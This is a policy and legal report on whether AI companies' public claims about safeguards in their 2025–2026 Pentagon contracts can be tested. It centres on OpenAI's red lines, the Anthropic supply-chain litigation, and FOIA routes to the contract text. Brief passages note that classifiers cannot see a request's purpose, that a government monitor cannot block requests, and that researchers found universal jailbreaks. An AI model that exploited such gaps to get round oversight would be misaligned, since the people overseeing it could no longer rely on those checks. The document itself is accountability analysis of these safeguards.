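# Holding AI companies accountable for public claims about undisclosed safety safeguards

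## What AI companies say about their government contracts, and what stays secret

Government contracts for artificial intelligence often limit how the customer may use the product. When the customer is a military, the public can read little or none of the contract. The companies still tell users, employees and investors that an agreement forbids certain uses, or that the model they deliver has built-in protections, and the public cannot check these claims against the text. Holding a company accountable for such claims requires someone who did not write the contract to find out whether they are accurate, and a law that imposes consequences if they are not.

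Here, a safeguard is anything a company presents as a limit on the use of its AI system, from a sentence in a contract to an engineer on site. A red line is a use the company says it will not allow under any contract.

Most of these statements date from 2026 and concern the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The main companies involved are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

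### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with all four companies, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of AI tools in areas from logistics to warfighting, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Neither side disputes these facts about Claude in the lawsuit that followed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

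Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful purposes" clause (also written "all lawful uses" or "any lawful use"), which lets the government use a system for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a use that Anthropic bans can still be legal, so a promise to obey the law does not replace a ban.

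Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the lawful-use language. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a vendor from defense work because it could be a channel for spying or sabotage. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

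The designation followed in early March, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts have so far ruled differently. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the designation under one procurement statute and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority judges had "no quarrel" with the California result under its narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed summary of the opinion. They read the 2018 law to cover any vendor who might alter a product so that it stops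 working as the Pentagon needs, whatever the vendor's motives.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

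Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. A company in that position has an incentive to make concessions in its contract while reassuring the public. That is a good reason to check whether any company has done so, though it doesn't prove that one has.

OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had begun negotiating only two days earlier, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that draws partly on private sources. OpenAI published an account of the deal on 28 February. Critics said the terms could still allow mass surveillance of Americans, and on 2 March the company announced additional contract language. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's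 chief executive, admitted that the rush to announce had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Google's agreement for classified work became public in late April. On 1 May, the Pentagon named eight companies that would put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Public accounts word the main term of these deals differently. The Department of War's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, uses the phrase "lawful operational use", while Oracle's announcement (2026) uses "lawful use". A New York Times report in the Miami Herald says the companies agreed to "any lawful use", the standard that Anthropic had resisted. An outsider cannot tell whether these phrases paraphrase one clause or several. Some of the deals may not even have had a final clause, since *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*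 (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the companies were still settling details.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has disclosed more about its contract terms than any competitor for this work, so its statements are the most useful to test. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) opens with three red lines: OpenAI's technology is not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

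The company then lists the safeguards that are supposed to enforce those red lines. It runs the models only in the cloud, where it can keep its own controls in place, and does not install them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical controls around a model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

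It also published a few paragraphs of the contract. The first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and oversight protocols. Others restrict using the system to direct weapons independently wherever law or policy requires human control, and rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That last phrase drew much of the criticism. Axios pointed out that it didn't rule out using the location records, browsing histories and financial data that anyone, including the government, can buy from data brokers.

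The language of 2 March addresses this gap. Under it the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to conduct surveillance of Americans at home, and it "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. Lawyers disagree about how much the qualifying words give away. OpenAI reported one more assurance, that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. Neither of the two new clauses that it printed contains that promise. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the provision was in the contract at all. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

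OpenAI published excerpts of the agreement, but not the full signed text. The excerpts do not show whether or how the contract defines "surveillance", which clause prevails when two conflict, or who decides whether a use is lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any contract, but the excerpts include no termination clause.

From here on, this report uses two sentences from OpenAI's post as test claims. The Model claim is: "We are not providing the DoW with 'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models". DoW is the Department of War, and a "guardrails off" model would lack the refusals and filters that ordinary users encounter. The Surveillance claim is the first of the red lines: "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance."

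OpenAI has made the second sentence a claim about the contract, not only a statement of principle. In the same post, the company answers "No" when asked whether the deal will enable mass surveillance of Americans, and says it had the exclusion made explicit in the contract. Later in 2026, a spokesman, Nate Evans, repeated the red line to The Intercept almost word for word and said it was "reflected in our signed agreement".

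The two claims require different evidence. OpenAI builds the models and knows what it delivers, so most of the evidence on whether the Model claim is true is in its own files. The Surveillance claim depends on the wording of a contract with another party and, if read plainly, on what that party then does.

### What the other companies have said

Anthropic says publicly that its terms ruled out the two uses and that it gave up the work rather than drop those terms. The ban is among the undisputed facts in the California ruling, so the first claim no longer depends on the company's word. The lawsuit also revealed that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is a purely contractual limit. The company has no technical means to enforce it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores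 and the monitor cannot block anything.

The court's account describes Anthropic as having much less control than thezvi reported in early March, when classifiers on Claude Gov could reportedly refuse requests outright and company engineers could monitor queries. The court's account deserves more weight because the government had good reason to contest it and did not. Still, Anthropic was answering the charge that it might sabotage its own product, so it had an interest in stressing how little control it had. A company that wants to reassure the public has an interest in stressing how much control it has.

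Google has worded its public position more carefully. It told Axios that it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). A company can support a consensus without writing it into a contract. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a report by The Information, the parties to Google's contract agree that the system "should not be used for" those purposes without appropriate human oversight, but Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, Google has given up the discretion over technical controls that OpenAI says it kept. Alex Turner, a scientist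 at Google DeepMind, dismissed the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

xAI gives an outsider least to work with. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract, and neither did Anthropic or Google. Silence has an advantage under laws that punish misleading statements, because a company that describes nothing is hard to accuse of describing it falsely. Any system of accountability that starts from public claims will bear hardest on the companies that say the most.

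### Four kinds of safeguard

The companies' assurances rest on contract clauses, usage policies, technical controls and staff. These safeguards work differently, and what outsiders cannot see varies from one to the next.

A contract clause binds the government directly, and the company can invoke it if the government breaks it, but only if the company learns of the breach. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Outsiders are in a worse position because they can't see the full contract or the conduct it governs.

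A usage policy is a company's list of forbidden uses, which customers accept as a condition of access. Companies publish these lists for ordinary customers, but the published version does not necessarily apply to everyone. The policy that Anthropic's Pentagon partners accepted had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

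Technical controls limit what the system itself will do. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers and flag or block some of them. A refusal does not depend on the customer's good faith, which is why OpenAI emphasizes its safety stack so strongly. But a classifier can only evaluate the text that passes through it. A request to sort a table of phone locations may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, and whether the search is lawful may depend on facts that aren't in the prompt.

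Researchers also can't learn much about the government versions by testing the public product. According to the California ruling, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one tailored to government. The two versions behaved differently by design. The same may be true of OpenAI's models, but nobody can check without access to a classified network.

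The last safeguard is OpenAI's cleared engineers, who might notice a misuse that no classifier would catch. The company has not said publicly how many there are, what they see, or whether they can stop a task. The released contract papers describe embedded engineers who help the military use the system, but the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology. An engineer who saw something wrong on a classified network could not lawfully describe the classified details to a reporter.

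### Reasons for secrecy, and objections to it

Some of this secrecy is justified. The 1 May agreements cover networks that carry secret data and the Pentagon's most highly classified systems. Publishing a full contract might show a foreign government which commands use which models and for what tasks. A detailed account of the safety stack would help anyone trying to get around it. Prices and engineering methods have commercial value, and the government cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy when it redacted the contract papers. A company may also lack the right to publish a contract on its own. thezvi thought Anthropic was wise not to share its terms without the Pentagon's permission.

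These reasons justify keeping some parts of a contract secret much better than others. A clause that forbids the surveillance of Americans reveals no target or method. OpenAI has published several such clauses, and a Pentagon official discussed the March wording with Axios, so neither party can easily argue that the wording of these limits is too sensitive to release. The remaining objection is that OpenAI chose the excerpts, and a definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could change what they mean.

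Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, told The Intercept that only the contract itself could settle the matter. He saw two unwelcome possibilities: OpenAI knew its red lines were empty, or it and the Pentagon understood the same words differently. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, first promised to explain the terms more fully but later told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) records a July request that seven of the other companies release their contracts in full.

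Mulligan may well be right on the narrow point, since a member of the public has no general right to demand a private company's contracts. Some public bodies can demand them, and the two that matter most here are federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It can compel a company to hand over documents and take it to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and its rules against fraud apply to private companies that raise money as well as publicly listed ones. Neither agency supervises military contracts, but they would examine whether a company's public statement misled the people who relied on it.

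## Breaking a public statement into claims that can be tested

To decide whether OpenAI had misled anyone, the FTC or the SEC would first have to work out what OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI's post about the Pentagon agreement mixes factual claims about the contract with beliefs, forecasts and commitments, sometimes in a single sentence. These types of statement can be wrong in different ways, and different people hold the evidence needed to check them.

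### Sorting the sentences

Express facts are the easiest to pick out. OpenAI's statement that it deploys its models only in the cloud is either true or false. Implied facts take more judgment to identify, because a reasonable reader has to infer them from what the company says. The phrase "in the loop", for instance, suggests that OpenAI's safety researchers see enough of the Pentagon's work to notice a problem.

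Testing a comparison requires evidence about both things and a common measure. An opinion is a statement of belief. A prediction is about events the company doesn't fully control, while a promise is about its own conduct. A failed prediction or broken promise isn't necessarily a lie, so the useful evidence is what the company knew or intended when it spoke.

The date of each statement matters. On 28 February, OpenAI wrote that its contract made explicit that lawful use does not cover mass domestic surveillance. The published clause that mentions "domestic surveillance" did not appear until 2 March. Testing the February statement against the March wording would credit OpenAI with words that, as far as outsiders can tell, were not yet in the contract.

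For each claim, the checker then asks what evidence would prove it wrong and who holds that evidence. The breakdown below applies these questions to eight statements from OpenAI's post.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence that would decide it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claim: no "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models" | Express fact, with an implied fact about how much protection remains | Training records, filter settings, and refusal tests on the delivered and public models | OpenAI; the Pentagon for its own tests |
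| Surveillance claim: "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" | Promise, with an implied fact about the contract | The full contract with its definitions; records of actual use | Both parties for the contract; mainly the Pentagon for use |
| "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments" | Comparison, worded as an opinion | The earlier agreements, a way of comparing them, and what OpenAI knew of them | The Pentagon for the agreements; OpenAI for its own knowledge |
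| "We retain full discretion over our safety stack" | Express fact about a legal right | The clause that grants the discretion, and any clause that overrides it | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
| The architecture "will enable us to independently verify" the red lines | Prediction about a technical ability | What OpenAI can see on the classified network; trials with planted misuse | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
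| "we are confident that this cannot happen" | Opinion about the future, with factual reasons attached | Legal and technical reviews from before 28 February, including any warnings | OpenAI |
| If the law changes, use must stay "aligned with the current standards" | Express fact about the contract's legal effect | A clause that fixes the law as of a certain date | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
| OpenAI "will not deploy without safety guardrails" | Promise | Plans at the time; later deliveries | OpenAI |

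Both test claims need to be split further. Read literally, the Model claim rules out only two extremes: a model with no safety training and guardrails that are switched off. A model that had some safety training but refused half as often as ChatGPT would not be "non-safety trained", and OpenAI could argue that its guardrails were still on. But many readers will take the sentence to mean that the Pentagon's model has roughly the same safeguards as everyone else's, or at least enough of them to enforce the red lines. Training records could settle the literal claim, but testing the implied one requires giving the Pentagon's model and ChatGPT the same requests and comparing their refusals.

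The difference between the two readings matters in practice because the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates" in a document published in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Fewer refusals alone would not prove deception. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to rank targets for drone strikes, but a military model could rank them and still have plenty of safety training. The comparison would therefore have to focus on requests that cross a red line.

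The Surveillance claim contains at least four propositions: (1) OpenAI has such a policy, (2) the contract imposes it on the Pentagon, (3) "mass domestic surveillance" covers what an ordinary reader would expect, and (4) nobody is using the system for such surveillance. The published clauses are relevant to the second and third. Only records of use can establish the fourth.

### Vague praise and stated goals

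In the same post, OpenAI writes, "We believe strongly in democracy." No document could prove that false, and no sensible person would rely on it when choosing a chatbot or buying shares. Lawyers call this kind of statement puffery, and companies accused of misleading the public often first argue that their statements were only puffery.

The leading case is *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a Medicare insurer for $3.8 billion. It told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to keep devoting "significant resources" to compliance. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations, and in January 2016 the regulator suspended enrollment. Shareholders sued when the stock fell.

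They lost because the court found the statements immaterial, meaning a reasonable investor would not have considered them important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The court called Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'". The statements in Cigna's regulatory filings were nearly as generic, and Cigna had surrounded them with warnings that the rules were complex and changeable.

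The judges contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer whose investors had won an earlier appeal. Jinkosolar had described its pollution equipment, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and a record free of penalties. This "confident detail" gave investors something to rely on. OpenAI's post is much closer to Jinkosolar's prospectus than to Cigna's filings. It describes a cloud-only deployment, classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared engineers, and it answers the question about mass surveillance with a flat "No". Google's stated support for a "consensus" is closer to Cigna's filings.

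The kind of document a statement appears in doesn't determine whether it can be tested. In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (S.D.N.Y. 2019), a trial judge refused to throw out claims about Signet's code of conduct, even though the company relied on *Singh*.

Goals raise a related problem, since a company can say it was only describing what it hoped to do. Coca-Cola argued this when Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued it under the District of Columbia's consumer protection statute. The company had announced targets such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025, and had spoken more loosely of a "World Without Waste". Earth Island alleged that Coca-Cola produced 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year and had no serious plan to meet its targets. The trial court dismissed the suit, partly because it found the statements aspirational.

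The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). It reasoned that a reasonable consumer can take a stated aspiration to mean that the company is taking, or intends to take, steps that could achieve it. If there are no such steps, the statement can mislead. The court also allowed Earth Island to combine statements from a website, a report and tweets, but warned against taking remarks out of context to create an unrepresentative picture. It found the complaint plausible but did not decide whether Coca-Cola had deceived anyone.

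The reasoning matters for a red line, which OpenAI says will "guide our work". Read with the rest of the post and what executives wrote on X, this apparent principle becomes a factual claim that OpenAI has taken particular steps to keep it.

### Opinions that carry facts

Putting "we think" or "we are confident" in front of a claim protects a company less than one might expect. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks.

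In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it is wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains an untrue factual claim, or if it misleads by omitting facts about its basis. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company looked into the question. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, the sentence leaves a false impression. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion. The case concerned a registration statement, a formal document that investors expect a company to prepare with care, and a court might expect less of a blog post written within a day of the deal.

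Applying *Omnicare* to "we are confident that this cannot happen" means checking OpenAI's files for whether a lawyer reviewed if the contract allowed the analysis of purchased data, and whether the company's own safety researchers agreed with the word "cannot". There were public reasons to doubt that word. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that they could find universal jailbreaks, meaning general methods of getting past a model's refusals, for every system. This makes "cannot" a bold claim for a company that knows the field, though it doesn't show that anyone has defeated the Pentagon's version.

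OpenAI also gave reasons for its confidence, and outsiders can test some of them. It said that powering fully autonomous weapons would require running a model on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only deployment rules out. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. If that is right, OpenAI's reason fails even if the company sincerely believed it.

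The comparison with Anthropic is harder to judge. OpenAI said it believed its guarantees were better "based on what we know", but Anthropic's contract was confidential, so the next question is how much OpenAI knew. The comparison also depends on how one measures guardrails. By the California court's account, Anthropic had two outright bans and no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI claims several kinds of technical control, but it published no equally direct ban in February. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that real leverage may come from controlling the infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore have more guardrails but weaker contractual limits. A reader who took "more guardrails" to mean "stricter limits" might have been misled, even though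 the claim is defensible as a count of guardrails.

### Half-truths and silence

A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the fuel's use in shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. When it later announced a fall in storage business, its share price dropped about 41 percent.

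The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure omissions do not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule against misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing about it has made a pure omission, while one who tells his parents he had dessert has told a half-truth.

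On that reasoning, xAI can't be held liable under this part of the rule for staying silent about its Pentagon contract. But OpenAI published several paragraphs of its contract and introduced them with the words "Here is the relevant language", so a reader could fairly infer that no other clause changes their meaning. If a definition elsewhere in the contract excludes purchased data from "surveillance", OpenAI has told the public a half-truth.

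*Macquarie* interprets one securities rule and doesn't govern consumer law. The statute in the Coca-Cola case also applies when a company fails to state a material fact and the omission tends to mislead.

### What the published clauses settle about surveillance

The February clauses allow "all lawful purposes" and tie their limits to existing law. Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that, on its face, the text gives OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid an otherwise lawful use. She thought the legal references still had some effect, because restating a law in a contract can let the company treat a violation as a breach of contract.

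In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the law lets agencies buy Americans' data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon already buys such data. According to Transformer, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and believed it needed no warrant.

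"Lawful" here partly means lawful in the government's own opinion. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that no independent court has ruled on these purchases and that the executive branch has never published its reasoning, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking requires a warrant.

In an early reply on X, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan was asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercial data at scale and answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed this was wrong by citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on government purchases of such data, including the Pentagon's. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but said the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance "a binding condition of use". She did not respond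 when Transformer pressed her on where the contract said so. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data from brokers and that both sides shared this interpretation, but he couldn't name a clause that supported it.

The clause that came closest barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge on 2 March, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that the agreement meant in practice that the system could not collect or analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that a ban with these qualifiers was still not a complete prohibition.

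She was right about the wording. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new forms of legal surveillance. The excerpts from 28 February therefore do not support OpenAI's claim that day that the contract made the exclusion explicit. An unpublished clause might have made it explicit, but when critics objected, OpenAI negotiated new wording instead of publishing such a clause.

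The March amendment improves OpenAI's position because it covers the "procurement or use" of purchased personal data. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who had read the first version as allowing anything lawful under current department policy. He thought the new language significantly improved the surveillance terms. At a minimum, the Pentagon can no longer easily defend deliberately tracking Americans by pointing out that it bought the data.

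### What only the full contract could settle

The amendment forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, warned that these words leave room for incidental collection and analysis. EFF made the same objection, because the government has long maintained that its programs collect Americans' communications only incidentally. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans without necessarily targeting any of them.

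The qualifiers would not excuse an analyst who asks the system to list Americans who visited a particular mosque, because the analyst is looking for them on purpose, however the data arrived. The harder dispute in that case is whether searching data counts as "surveillance". According to Laperruque, the government has long argued that only collecting it does. The word "use" in the amendment suggests that searching counts too, but the excerpts contain no definition. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" without a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results, or procedures for handling them.

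The amendment's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", is ambiguous too. It could mean that the ban supports those laws, or that it forbids only what they already forbid. Tillipman favors the narrower reading because the rest of the published text leaves interpretation to the government. A clause specifying which reading prevails would settle the question, and the drafting history might too.

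OpenAI also says the agreement would hold the Pentagon to today's standards even if the law changed. Mulligan explained that the company "intended" applicable law to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld reply that courts ordinarily read such phrases to mean the law at the time of performance. They rely on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings institutions had agreed to follow "all applicable" statutes and regulations. They say the Supreme Court read this to include later laws. Parties who want the law as of a particular date to apply can write a "freezing clause", but OpenAI has not published one.

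Their argument about the ordinary meaning of "applicable law" is persuasive, but they go too far in suggesting that a freezing clause would constrain Congress. Congress could relax surveillance law while the Pentagon remained bound by a promise to use one product more narrowly than the new law allowed. Tillipman is more careful in Washington Technology, arguing that the text's citation of a weapons directive by date offers limited support for OpenAI's reading and that the full wording could create a real restriction. The support is even weaker for surveillance, because the years 1947 and 1978 are part of the statutes' names and the clause refers to "applicable DoD directives" without dates.

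Testing the promise to exclude intelligence agencies means establishing what it covers as well as whether it is true. Mulligan reportedly told Brown that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs intelligence activities. But the Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs the military, so Jain thought that excluding Title 50 would narrow the problem without solving it. Excluding the agencies by name, as OpenAI's March statement suggests the contract does, would be stronger, but the contract would still have to address joint task forces and requests that other Pentagon offices run on an agency's behalf.

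OpenAI could terminate for a breach only after the surveillance had happened, and its right to do so is also uncertain because federal contracts do not work like ordinary ones. Tillipman explains that under the usual procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep working and seek compensation later. If this deal is an "other transaction", the flexible type of agreement the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI prototypes, OpenAI has only the termination rights it negotiated.

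A technical control could block the request before that. But if the safety stack refuses a search that the Pentagon considers lawful, it is unclear whether OpenAI's "full discretion" or the Pentagon's right to "all lawful purposes" would prevail. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would say its right prevails. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which describes bargaining power rather than a contractual right. If the agreement lets OpenAI block lawful uses that cross its red lines, the loose wording of the surveillance clauses matters much less. OpenAI could show that it has this right by publishing the one provision that grants it.

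## Getting evidence about a confidential contract

As long as OpenAI withholds that provision, anyone testing its claims has to look for evidence elsewhere. The Pentagon also has a copy of the signed agreement, and any member of the public can request it. Members of Congress, auditors, employees and litigants can sometimes learn more, but they often can't share what they learn.

### Asking the Pentagon for its copy

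The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and a signed contract is an agency record. The agency must normally decide within 20 working days, though agencies often miss this deadline. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester who gets nothing can sue, and the judge can read the withheld pages in private. Three of the law's nine exemptions matter most for AI contracts.

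Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Officials can classify information only if they can describe how its release would damage national security, so not every line of a contract for work on a classified network is secret. Judges usually accept a plausible sworn explanation of the damage. Such an explanation would be easy to write for a clause naming the networks and commands that use a model, and much harder for a clause that only forbids a use of the model.

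Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a company. The Supreme Court made it much broader in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store took in from food stamps. For decades, courts had generally required proof that releasing such figures would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

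An AI company can easily meet that test, and the Pentagon must let it object before releasing its information. But OpenAI can hardly claim that it keeps its published clauses private. A requester can also argue that the government did not "obtain" a negotiated restriction from the company, because the restriction did not come from the company alone. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee actual harm from a release in order to withhold information, although courts disagree about what counts as harm to a business after *Argus Leader*.

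Exemption 5 covers internal government documents, including drafts. It can't protect a signed contract, but it can protect some of the negotiating history, which might show what the parties meant by "Consistent with applicable laws". The Pentagon could probably withhold its own lawyers' notes on that phrase. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters between an agency and Indian tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. OpenAI was on the other side of the negotiation, so the same reasoning should apply to drafts the Pentagon sent it, although the Pentagon could still try to withhold them under Exemption 4.

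If the agreement is an "other transaction", a separate statute also lets the Pentagon withhold, for five years after receipt, the proposals, business plans and confidential technical information that companies submit for such deals. The Pentagon could therefore withhold OpenAI's description of its safety stack until 2031. The statute does not list the signed agreement itself.

Requests about military AI have had poor results. The Pentagon withheld 5,000 pages from a journalist who asked how it used AI, citing an exemption for critical infrastructure. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained why the exemption applied, but did not rule for either side, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had paid a generative AI company more than $100,000, answered a request about the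 work with completely blacked-out pages, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

Procurement databases are quicker to search but contain less. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch that only users logged in to the federal contracting site could see. An entry like this helps a requester ask for the right document by showing that a contract exists and what it cost, but it doesn't show what the contract forbids.

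### What The Intercept obtained

The Intercept's lawsuit against the Pentagon has produced far more. The outlet requested final, executed contract documents from the four AI companies and excluded drafts. By September 2026 it had received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements and later amendments.

The readable parts show that all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on model performance and to forecast the risks of their own products, The Intercept reported. If OpenAI delivered those forecasts, the Pentagon has records of what the company said privately about its models' weaknesses. A checker could compare those records with the company's public statements.

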